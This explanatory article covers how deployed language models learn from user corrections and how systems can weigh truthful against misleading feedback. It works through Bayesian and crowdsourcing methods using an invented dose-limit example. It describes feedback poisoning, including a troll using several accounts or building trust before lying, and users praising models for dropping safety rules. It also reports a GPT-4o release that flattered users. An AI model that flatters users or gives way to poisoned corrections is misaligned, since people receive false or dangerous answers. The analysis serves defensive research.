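# Learning from user corrections in deployed language models: telling truthful feedback from misleading feedback

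## How a deployed model learns from its users

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, come from training on a very large body of text. That text stops at some date and contains errors, so the model makes mistakes, which users often point out. A correction is a user's message or rating that marks the model's output as wrong, with or without a proposed replacement. Developers would like models to learn from corrections, which are plentiful and free, but some of them are false.

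Suppose a chatbot answers that an adult may take at most 40 mg a day of a certain medicine (the medicine and all the figures are invented). Ruth replies that the regulator lowered the limit to 30 mg last month. In another conversation, Karl replies that the limit is 60 mg. Ruth is right and Karl is wrong, but the chatbot's training text ends a year earlier and gives only the 40 mg limit, so it contradicts both equally. A web search might show who is right, or a trusted annotator, a person whose judgment the system takes as correct, could look it up. Without such help, the system has only two unsupported messages from strangers. If it ignores both, everyone who asks keeps getting a limit that is now too high, but if it accepts Karl's, some people get a limit twice as high as the correct one.

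### Truth and motive

Ruth's message is a truthful correction because its content is true. Karl's is a misleading correction, which is mistaken if he misread a leaflet, for example, or deliberate if he knows that 60 mg is false. Feedback poisoning is giving false feedback on purpose so that a model trained on it changes in a chosen way. Users did something similar to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

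Researchers often classify users rather than messages. They call a user who gives feedback in good faith a helper, and one who gives false feedback deliberately or carelessly a troll. These labels are useful shorthand, but they don't show whether a particular message is true. Even if Ruth reported the new limit only to embarrass the company behind the chatbot, the limit would still be 30 mg.

Users who mean to help can still give misleading feedback when they cannot see what the model did. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a small model as a customer-service agent and trained it each night on the attempts that simulated customers seemed to approve of. The customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. Of the attempts used for training, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real customers might judge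 the agent's work more or less accurately.

Sincere praise can also teach a model the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users tend to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In many of the praised exchanges in one of their two collections of real chats, users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

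A user's motive still helps predict their later corrections. Someone who reads leaflets carelessly will make mistakes on unrelated points, while someone who wants the chatbot to give out 60 mg will focus on that claim, word it plausibly and perhaps come back under another name.

### The forms that feedback takes

The most visible way for users to give feedback is through rating buttons. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's interface in May 2023, which had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a text box for comments, and a question after each regenerated answer about whether it was better, worse or the same. Users rarely press these buttons. In a chat assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted ratings on about 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, compared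 with 10,337 cases in which users repeated their request and 4,773 in which they rephrased it. Users who do rate answers are also unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that they are a self-selected group who may rate mainly the very good and very bad answers.

The text of the conversations contains much more feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read a sample of chats from a public collection. Of the 223 conversations they kept, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. The table gives their five categories of feedback, with examples from the dose conversation.

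| Form | What a user might write | Instances out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "What is the most an adult can take in a day?" | 37 |
| Asking for something missing | "Does that hold for people over 70?" | 24 |
| Correction with the answer | "No, the limit is 30 mg now." | 18 |
| Correction without the answer | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Thanks, that helps." | 9 |

The kind of message that Ruth and Karl sent is thus fairly rare in short chats, but feedback in general becomes common as conversations get longer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were retries of an earlier request with a refinement or complaint added, and after the fifth turn 83% were. Praise made up 1.25%.

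Detecting feedback automatically introduces its own errors, so a system can misread what a user meant before it assesses whether the user is right. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, it returned 134 passages. Of these, 58 matched the human labels, though many of the rest were debatable.

Some users correct a model's work without commenting on it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, measures whether code written by its model Composer stays in the user's project. Code that the user deletes or rewrites counts as a kind of negative feedback.

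Researchers disagree about how to interpret a user's silence. The instructions that *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) gives to its feedback-reading model count simply moving on to the next stage as a sign of approval. This makes sense for a task with stages, because a dissatisfied user would be unlikely to proceed. Kongsilp treats silence as no information, which is safer in the case of the dose limit, because most people who read "40 mg" cannot know that it is out of date and will move on satisfied.

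### Fact and taste

Ruth and Karl can each be wrong about the dose limit. But if Ruth adds that she would like the answer in a single sentence, she can hardly be wrong about her own preference. The system then has to determine whether other users share it.

A user's correction often shouldn't change the answers other users get. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real chats should apply to all future users with the same question. It judged that 47.9% should, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. So roughly half of real complaints apply only to one person or one occasion. Users' preferences also conflict. Among 5,000 WildChat users,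 Jin and colleagues found that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow, so a model that learns the majority's preference gets worse for about a quarter of its users.

A single message can mix factual corrections with personal preferences. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a model split each message into its smallest parts and test whether every fully valid answer to the original request must have the property each part describes. A factual correction passes, so it changes the model's default behaviour. A wish for a kitchen analogy fails, because answers without one are also valid, so it becomes a refinement that the model applies only on suitable occasions. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request for a poem. The test determines how widely a lesson should apply, but it is much less useful for judging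 whether the lesson is true, because a user could present either "30 mg" or "60 mg" as the figure that every valid answer must contain.

Users don't always make clear which kind of feedback they are giving. A user who replies "You're being too cautious" to the 40 mg limit might be complaining about tone or making Karl's claim in another form.

### Where a lesson is kept, and whom it reaches

The simplest way for a chatbot to use a correction is to keep it in the conversation. Earlier messages are part of the input for the next answer, so Ruth's message can change that answer without changing the model itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such feedback helps. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A large model repaired 86% of the errors unaided and 96% with feedback, while a small one went from 43% to 78%. The feedback in this test was true by design.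 Complaints from real chats produced similar gains, but the score for those measured whether the new answer addressed the complaint, so an answer that adopted Karl's 60 mg could well have counted as a success.

A model loses what it learned from a user when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. One option is a memory, which is text kept outside the model and supplied to it in later conversations. ChatGPT has had one since 2024. At first it mostly held details that users asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now also compiles notes from past chats and revises them as they go out of date. Users can read a summary of these notes, correct it and delete items, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

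The other option is to change the weights by further training. The model then doesn't need the lesson stored as text, but people can't find and delete the lesson as they could a note.

Who an update affects matters more than where it is stored. A personal update applies only to the user it came from, while a shared update changes the model for everyone. Karl's 60 mg figure endangers only Karl if it stays in his own ChatGPT memory, but it endangers anyone who asks about the medicine if it enters the weights that all users share. Likewise, a 30 mg limit stored only in Ruth's memory protects only Ruth.

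Shared updates can follow users' reactions quickly. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor can train a new version of Composer on these reactions, test it and release it as often as every five hours. A faulty update can also affect every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began restoring the previous model three days after the release.

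Memories are usually personal and weights are usually shared, but there are exceptions. Kongsilp worked with a small set of add-on weights meant to be stored on one user's device and learn only from that user. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on, so something Karl taught his own chatbot can be used to update the shared weights.

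By that stage, the correction may no longer be linked to Karl. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's identity before using it. This protects privacy but makes it hard to estimate source reliability, meaning how often a given user's corrections are true, because that requires linking the user's corrections to each other.

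### From feedback to weights

The idea of a chatbot that trains on its own conversations is older than ChatGPT. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built one for small talk in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). It estimated from each message whether the other person was satisfied. If so, that message became an example to imitate. Otherwise, the bot asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later trained on the reply. Its accuracy at picking the right response out of 20 rose from 30% to 40% when it had started with little training data, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started with a lot. Nobody checked the replies before training, but this did little harm with paid participants chatting about pizza and pets.

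Present-day systems mostly rely on preference tuning, a training method that makes responses users rated well more probable and responses they rated badly less probable. People cannot rate every response needed for this training, so developers commonly build a reward model first. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then use its predictions in place of human ratings. A reward model therefore learns what people approve of. If its raters all rely on last year's leaflet, which lists an outdated dose of 40 mg, it will score "40 mg" above the correct "30 mg".

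A rating also carries very little information. Ruth's thumbs-down makes "40 mg" less probable without favouring 30 over 60. Newer methods try to learn from the user's words as well. Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer to address the user's complaint, use a reward model to discard rewrites that seem worse, and then train the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a method that needs no rewrite. It computes how probable each word of the original answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards those probabilities. In their example, a user wants only a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words become less probable, so the model learns to omit them.

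After training on 14,000 real conversations in this way, one model improved slightly on tests of instruction-following and general knowledge, despite whatever false feedback the conversations contained. These broad tests would not show whether it had learned a wrong dose limit. The method trains the model toward the answer it would have given if it had seen the user's message first. If the model gives way to Karl in conversation, the method would therefore train it to give Karl's answer to everyone.

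Label noise is incorrect feedback in training data, such as a thumbs-down on a correct answer or thanks for a failure. Random noise mostly slows learning, because the errors tend to cancel out with enough data. Jackson and colleagues call their signal noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. Errors that favour the same wrong answer don't cancel out. If twenty accounts wrongly report that a dose limit is 60 mg, because of a popular rumour or because one person owns all twenty, more data makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

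## Theory: what a correction is evidence of

Ruth's message about the dose limit is testimony, because the chatbot has no access to the regulator's decision, only to someone's report of it. How much the report should change the chatbot's answer depends on how probable such a message would be if the limit had changed and how probable it would be if the limit had not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, uses these two probabilities to calculate the size of the change.

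### How far one message should move belief

Suppose there are only two possibilities: the limit is still 40 mg (call this A), or the regulator has lowered it to 30 mg (B). The model is 90% sure of A, so the odds on B are 1 to 9. Honest users are imperfect. If B is true, an honest user says B with probability 0.8, because some people have missed the news. If A is true, an honest user still says B with probability 0.1, because some people misread things. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a correction is if its content is true than if it is false, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The rule is:

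posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds on B are 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, so one message from a user known to be honest raises the probability of B from 10% to 47%. At that point the chatbot should neither adopt the new limit nor keep stating the old one with confidence.

Some users may also be hostile, saying B with probability 0.8 when it is false and never when it is true. The system cannot distinguish them from the other users, so each probability in the ratio has to be an average over both kinds. If one user in ten is hostile, the probability of hearing B when B is true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When B is false it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the ratio is about 4.2.

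| Share of hostile users | Likelihood ratio | Belief in B after one message (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 47% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 32% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1% |

With these figures, the ratio falls to 1 when about 47% of users are hostile. Near that point a correction carries almost no information, and well above it a correction is evidence against its own content. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call a source anti-reliable when its claims count as evidence against themselves. Their example is a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes a buyer prefer the other. A consistent liar is more useful than a source who answers at random, because a listener can learn from the liar by reversing the answers.

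The ratio depends on the hostile share of people who write in, which may be far higher than the hostile share of all users. Suppose only 1% of users are hostile, but they write at every opportunity while honest users write at one in twenty. Hostile users then make up about 17% of potential correctors, and the ratio drops from 8 to about 3.

A message also changes what the system should believe about its sender. In the earlier example with one hostile user in ten, after Ruth writes, the probability is 32% that she is honest and right, 36% that she is honest and mistaken, and 32% that she is hostile. The probability that she is hostile has more than tripled, only because she reported something to which the model assigned a low probability. People reason in a similar way. Collins and colleagues gave participants expected claims and unexpected ones, such as that valium is among the best remedies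 for a bad cough, and found that people revised their trust in the speaker according to how expected the claim was.

### When a second message adds nothing

If a second honest user independently says B, the odds rise by another factor of 8, to 64/9, and belief in B reaches 88%. If the second message comes from another account of Ruth's, the odds should stay at 8/9 and belief in B at 47%. She would have sent it whether or not the limit had changed, so its likelihood ratio, given the first message, is 1. A system that mistakes the two accounts for two people will wrongly raise its belief to 88%.

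Separate, honest people can also amount to one source. Suppose that people wrongly report 30 mg only because of a misprinted leaflet. If the limit is still 40 mg, there is a one-in-eight chance that such a leaflet is in circulation, and each of its readers then reports 30 mg with probability 0.8. The probability of one false report is 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1, as before. The probability of two false reports is 1/8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.08, against 0.64 for two true ones, so the ratio is still 8. Ten reports would also give a ratio of 8, because the first is already enough to show that either the regulator or the printer has changed the number, and the rest are no help in telling which.

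Most real dependence is partial. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it in nine language models from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate logically. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human judges did better, with every ten labels equivalent to roughly four to six independent votes. That estimate treats the human judges as interchangeable, and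 their task was very different from reporting dose limits. Still, it suggests that a crowd of well-meaning users provides noticeably fewer independent votes than it has members.

When reports really are independent, agreement between them raises trust in the users as well as belief in the claim. If one user in ten is hostile, a second independent report of 30 mg raises belief in the new limit from 32% to 67% and lowers the probability that Ruth is hostile from 32% to 16%.

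### Estimating reliability without knowing the truth

All these calculations assume that we know how often users are right. Developers don't usually have these figures, but they can estimate them by comparing users with one another, as long as several users judge the same claims. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable.

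In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees, and every rater has an error table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. Karl's table might show that he calls 20% of true claims true and 70% of false claims true. The model also includes the overall share of items with each label. Its main assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed.

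If the error tables were known, Bayes' rule would give the labels, and if the labels were known, simple counting would give the error tables. Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which applies the method to language models used as raters, writes out the steps:

1. For each claim, take the overall share of each label and multiply it by the probability, from each rater's error table, of the answer that the rater gave. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities that the claim is true or false.
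2. Recount every rater's error table using those probabilities. A claim that is 90% likely to be true counts as 0.9 of a true claim and 0.1 of a false one.

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The first round needs a starting guess, often the majority vote.

Bonald and Combes (2016) prove in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that when raters are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible decision is a weighted vote in which more accurate raters count for more. A rater who is right with probability *p* gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)). A user who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and outvotes five users who are right 60% of the time, who have a weight of 0.4 each. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right 25% of the time has a weight of −1.1, so when that person calls a claim false,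 the claim becomes more likely to be true.

All of this depends on different users judging the same claims. Bonald and Combes show that the number of claims needed to estimate users' reliability grows with the inverse square of the chance that a given user judges a given claim. If users judge one claim in a hundred instead of one in ten, the system needs a hundred times as many claims for the same accuracy. In ordinary chat, users rarely judge the same claim, because Ruth and Karl each see only their own conversation.

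The model also treats all claims as equally hard, but real ratings contradict this. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fitted it to five dentists' ratings of X-rays for early tooth decay and to online workers' ratings of sentence pairs. It failed to reproduce the pattern of ratings in both cases, while a model with a separate difficulty for each item succeeded. Difficulty matters for corrections because a confusing leaflet leads many honest users to make the same mistake, and the method then counts their agreement as accuracy. When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's procedure to the nine correlated language models, it got 70.7% of the items right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote.

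### The mirror image

Even with plenty of overlap and no copying, the ratings leave one question open. Suppose four users judge six proposed corrections.

| Proposed correction | Ruth | Omar | Karl | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true | false |
| 5 | false | true | true | true |
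| 6 | false | false | true | true |

If we start the procedure by trusting Ruth, corrections 1 and 2 are labeled true and the other four false. On those labels, Ruth is right six times out of six, Omar five times, Lena once and Karl never. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops. If we start by trusting Karl instead, corrections 3 to 6 are labeled true and the other two false. Karl is then right six times, Lena five times, Omar once and Ruth never, and the procedure stops there too.

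Both solutions fit the table equally well. In the first, Ruth says "true" exactly when a correction is true, and in the second, exactly when it is false, so her answers are equally probable under both. The same holds for the other three users. The second solution swaps the helpers and the trolls, and changes the share of true corrections from two in six to four in six. Han and colleagues describe the same pair of solutions, one with cooperative raters and the other with adversarial raters and the shares inverted.

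More ratings of the same kind would not help, for a reason that shows up in the algebra. Bonald and Combes measure reliability on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). For any two independent users, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their reliabilities. Call this quantity *c*. With three users, the three products give the square of each user's reliability:

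(reliability of user 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, three users who are right 90%, 80% and 25% of the time have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, and the pairwise products are 0.48, −0.40 and −0.30. For the first user, the formula gives 0.48 × −0.40 / −0.30 = 0.64, whose square root is either 0.8 or −0.8. The pattern of agreement doesn't determine which sign is correct, but choosing the sign for one user fixes the signs for the others.

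Duplicate accounts also badly distort the estimate. Three accounts that all belong to Karl always agree, so all three products equal 1 and the formula gives each account a reliability of 1 or −1, even if Karl decides his answers by tossing a coin.

Disagreement can still prove that at least one judge in a group falls below a required standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses it to detect this with no false alarms. Ruth and Karl disagree about all six corrections, so their right answers add up to six. If the system requires each of them to get at least four right, at least one of them has failed, but the table doesn't show which.

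### Anchors from outside the ratings

Choosing between the two solutions takes an anchor, meaning some assumption or fact that does not come from the pattern of agreement.

The simplest anchor is to assume an honest majority. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, assume that raters say "mostly the truth", which rules out the mirrored solution. Their condition depends on average reliability more than on the number of reliable raters. Three users who are right 90% of the time satisfy it even alongside ten who are right 40% of the time, because the three users' combined margin of right over wrong answers (3 × 0.8) is larger than the ten users' margin of wrong over right (10 × 0.2). Han and colleagues assume that every rater does better than chance, which suits dentists but excludes trolls. In the table above, two users disagree with two others,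 so assuming an honest majority doesn't settle the answer, and if Karl opens two more accounts, it favors his.

A second anchor is the model's existing competence. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) gives each user a trust score, the share of that user's labels that match the classifier's own, and ignores users with low scores. This works even when only one person sees each item. It assumes that the classifier is usually right about those items, and results were better when the system trusted everyone for the first three rounds of training. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, relies on a weaker assumption, that most of what a chatbot writes is acceptable, and points out that something has to be trusted.

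Vague prior knowledge is little help in judging whether a source is reliable. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that received a series of reports from a source of unknown quality. Some agents revised their trust in the source based on how well each report fitted their current beliefs. When these agents began with no useful information about the claim, they were hardly more accurate than agents whose trust never changed. If they began by mildly trusting a source that consistently lied, they did not discover that it was lying.

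Checkable evidence is much stronger. Suppose Ruth links to a notice on the regulator's website. If the chance of finding such a notice there is 0.8 when the limit has changed to 30 mg and 0.001 when it is still 40 mg, the likelihood ratio is 800, and belief in 30 mg rises from 10% to 99%, whatever Ruth's motives. This assumes that the fact is publicly recorded, that the system reads the record correctly, and that the user could not have planted it. The last assumption holds for the regulator's site, which Karl cannot edit, but may well fail for a wiki.

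The last candidate is a trusted annotator. In the table, one reliable verdict on correction 1 is enough to show which pair of users is truthful, and a small set of such verdicts can serve as a reference for interpreting a much larger set of ratings. This assumes that the annotator is right and up to date, and that users are as reliable on unchecked claims as on checked ones.

A patient troll can break that second condition. If Karl gives 49 true answers out of 50 on matters he does not care about, his record suggests a likelihood ratio of about 49. Applying that ratio to his claim that the limit is 60 mg would raise a 10% belief in the claim to 84%. Dawid and Skene's error tables have the same weakness, because they describe a rater's average behavior and Karl needs to lie only once.

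### Facts newer than the training data

Ruth's correction is about as hard to recognize as a truthful correction can be, because what the model already learned is evidence against it. The more confident an outdated model is, the higher the probability it assigns to an honest user with new information being hostile. Suppose the old leaflets are so consistent that the model assigns 99% probability to 40 mg, and one user in ten is hostile. Ruth's message then raises the probability of the new limit from 1% to only 4%, while raising the probability that she is hostile from 10% to 45%.

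The 99% prior is part of the problem. A thousand leaflets that copy one register are a single source, and they are evidence only of what the limit was when the training text ended. If regulators change one such limit in twenty each year, a model whose text is a year old should allow about 5% for a change, however many leaflets agree. That correction is worth making, but it makes Karl's claim more probable as well as Ruth's. Unless reductions are more common than increases, his 60 mg starts from the same probability as her 30 mg, and a stranger's word multiplies the odds of each by the same amount.

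Trust scores based on agreement with the model make it harder over time to tell truthful feedback from misleading feedback. Suppose Ruth, a pharmacist, writes only when a limit has changed. Every message she sends contradicts the model, so her score stays at zero, while a troll can earn a good score by confirming things everyone knows. Lockhart and colleagues could not have run into this problem because they used fixed collections of newsgroup posts and news articles whose correct labels never changed.

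An honest majority may not help Ruth either, because in the first weeks after the change most users still sincerely believe that 40 mg is correct and will say so. Independent reports from other pharmacists, the regulator's notice or a trusted annotator would help. Once one of these has confirmed the change, a system that still links Ruth's reports to one another can also mark her earlier ones as right, which gives her next one more weight.

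## Theory: learning speed against trust

The chatbot can safely change its answer once the regulator's notice has confirmed Ruth's report. The decision is harder before then, when the chatbot has only a report or two and nothing to check them against. A chatbot that adopts 30 mg on Ruth's word alone corrects its error as early as possible, but it will adopt 60 mg on Karl's word just as quickly. One that waits for ten people to agree is harder to mislead, but it gives the outdated limit to everyone who asks in the meantime.

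### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave this kind of decision its standard form. The tester takes observations one at a time and adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. If the total reaches an upper threshold, the tester accepts the new claim. If it falls to a lower one, the tester rejects it. In between, the tester waits for another observation. The thresholds depend on two error rates, the chance α of accepting a false claim and the chance β of rejecting a true one:

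upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

Suppose the developers want to be 99% sure of the 30 mg limit before they change the answer for everyone. Starting from 10%, they need a combined ratio of 891, because 1/9 × 891 = 99. The upper threshold is then ln 891, or 6.79. If the developers accept missing one real change in twenty, the lower threshold is −2.99 and α is about 0.1%.

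With the honest users of the previous section, each report of 30 mg adds ln 8, or 2.08. A user who says that the limit is still 40 mg subtracts 1.50, because that message has probability 0.2 if the limit has changed and 0.9 if it hasn't. Five messages might go like this:

| Message | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "30 mg" | +2.08 | 2.08 |
| "30 mg" | +2.08 | 4.16 |
| "40 mg" | −1.50 | 2.65 |
| "30 mg" | +2.08 | 4.73 |
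| "30 mg" | +2.08 | 6.81 (accept) |

If the first two users had both said 40 mg, the total would have been −3.01 and the system would have rejected the change.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. Their proof covers a choice between two exactly specified alternatives, but a chatbot's developers only have estimates of the ratios. Still, it means that the system needs better evidence, rather than a cleverer stopping rule, to become both faster and safer.

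### The price of waiting

The table shows how many agreeing, independent corrections it takes to raise belief from 10% to various levels. A ratio of 8 corresponds to honest users, and a ratio of 4.2 to a population where one user in ten is hostile.

| Belief required | Combined ratio | Corrections at 8 each | At 4.2 each | At 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
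| 99% | 891 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 8,991 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

Waiting for 99% confidence instead of 90% requires only one more correction from honest users here, but few people write in. If one in a thousand users who see the error reports it, on average 4,000 people see the wrong limit before the system reaches 99%. That number rises to 5,000 at a ratio of 4.2 and 10,000 at a ratio of 2. Reaching 99% therefore takes four to ten days for a medicine that a thousand people ask about every day, and more than a year for one that ten people a day ask about.

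A system that counts only reports can also accept a false claim, because its total never falls. If the limit is still 40 mg, perhaps one reader in 8,000 will report 30 mg by mistake, so after 32,000 readers the system will have four false reports and accept them. Kongsilp's rule that silence carries no information makes sense for a single conversation, but a running total has to count silence against the claim. With these reporting rates, every thousand silent readers should subtract about 0.9 from the total. Counting silence raises the average number of people who see the wrong limit from 4,000 to roughly 6,000.

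### One person with several accounts

Requiring more agreeing corrections does more to delay truthful corrections than to stop Karl. He can produce four agreeing corrections in an afternoon by opening four accounts. If the developers raise the requirement from four to ten, he has to open six more accounts, while honest users receive another 6,000 wrong answers before enough of them have written.

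The calculation should allow for the possibility that one person sent all the messages. Suppose that one false claim in a hundred attracts somebody willing to open as many accounts as it takes. The probability of seeing many agreeing accounts when the claim is false is then at least 1%, so the combined ratio cannot exceed 100. Belief that starts at 10% therefore cannot rise above 92%, even if a thousand accounts agree. To reach 99% on agreement alone, the developers would need good reason to think that fewer than one false claim in 891 attracts such a campaign.

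Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, studied a similar problem in agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents can store lessons for later use, and several may record the same lesson because they all copied it from one source. In a simulated test, 60% of the lessons accepted by a plain count were false. Counting distinct sources did no better, at 63%. Qi and colleagues then grouped observations that shared a prompt, a tool or an earlier message, looked for evidence against each lesson, and sent the doubtful cases (15% of the total) to a person for review. This reduced the false share to 4%.

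Real records were harder for the method. On 120 candidate lessons from the researchers' own project, it cut the false share from 44% to 3% but sent 69% of candidates to human review. A simpler rule, which sent a candidate to review whenever its sources weren't independent, was about as safe and sent only 49%. Reviewers then examined 133 candidates from outside the project and judged none safe to store automatically. Most were doubtful to begin with, but 11 had passed an automatic check.

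### What should move the thresholds

If the system had to decide now, it should change its answer when the probability that the correction is true exceeds

F / (F + D)

where F is the harm of a false update and D is the harm of keeping an outdated answer. Requiring 99% thus amounts to treating a false update as 99 times as harmful as a delayed one. This may be reasonable for Karl's 60 mg, which could lead people to take too much. Wrongly lowering the limit to 30 mg would leave some people undertreated, which for many medicines is less dangerous, so the same chatbot could accept Ruth's correction at 90% and still hold Karl's to 99%. The chatbot also has options that cost less than a new answer. At 50% it could warn readers that the limit may have changed, or look for the regulator's notice.

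Acting sooner is less risky for a system that can undo its mistakes. *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a memory for agents in which each entry records the entries it came from. If the owner revokes a source, everything derived from it becomes invalid. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that recording the source and version of each item when an agent stores it makes it possible to audit and roll back the memory later. Model weights hold no such record, so although developers can restore an earlier version of the model, they lose whatever else it has learned since. Training cycles as short as Cursor's five hours help only after somebody has noticed the error, and rolling back the model can't help a person who has already taken 60 mg.

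Rare topics need a different kind of evidence, because reports about an obscure medicine may never reach a threshold that reports about a common one reach in days. Lowering the threshold for rare topics would be risky, since few users would contradict Karl there. One document that can be checked is more useful for these topics than waiting for a fourth user's report.

A plain running total responds slowly when a fact changes. If a hundred people confirmed the 40 mg limit while it was correct, the total would stand at −150, and it would take 73 reports of the new limit to get back to zero. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total go below zero. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) adapts the rule to a network of sensors in which an adversary controls at most M. Each sensor has its own total, and the system declares a change when L of them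 are above the threshold at the same time. If L is larger than M, the adversary's sensors cannot raise a false alarm by themselves. Pharmacists who report regularly could serve as the sensors, but most users write only once.

Distrusting honest users also slows learning. Suppose a filter removes every hostile user, which raises the ratio from 4.2 to 8 and reduces the number of corrections needed to reach 99% from five to four. Without the filter, the five corrections take 5,000 readers to arrive. With it, the four take 4,000, or 8,000 if the filter also silences half the honest users. So even a filter that catches every hostile user slows learning if it discards more than a fifth of truthful corrections. Experiments with simulated users measure the accuracy lost by discarding them.

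### Bounds on learning from corrupted feedback

A sequential test decides one claim at a time, while training uses a large number of ratings at once. If the ratings contain random errors at known rates, the system can correct for them on average. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did so for an automated judge that gives each attempt at a task a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. They replaced each verdict with

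(verdict − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Across three sets of tasks, training on the corrected verdicts raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with training on the raw ones. Sumyk and Kosovan consider false positives more harmful than false negatives because false positives reward failed attempts, while false negatives mainly slow learning.

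The correction increases the amount of data the system needs, because dividing by a small number magnifies random variation. The amount needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the denominator. For the honest users in the dose example, the denominator is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. With 10% hostile users, it drops to 0.55 and the system needs about 1.6 times as much data. With 30%, it drops to 0.25 and the system needs about eight times as much. These figures assume that the errors are random, but Karl chooses what to lie about.

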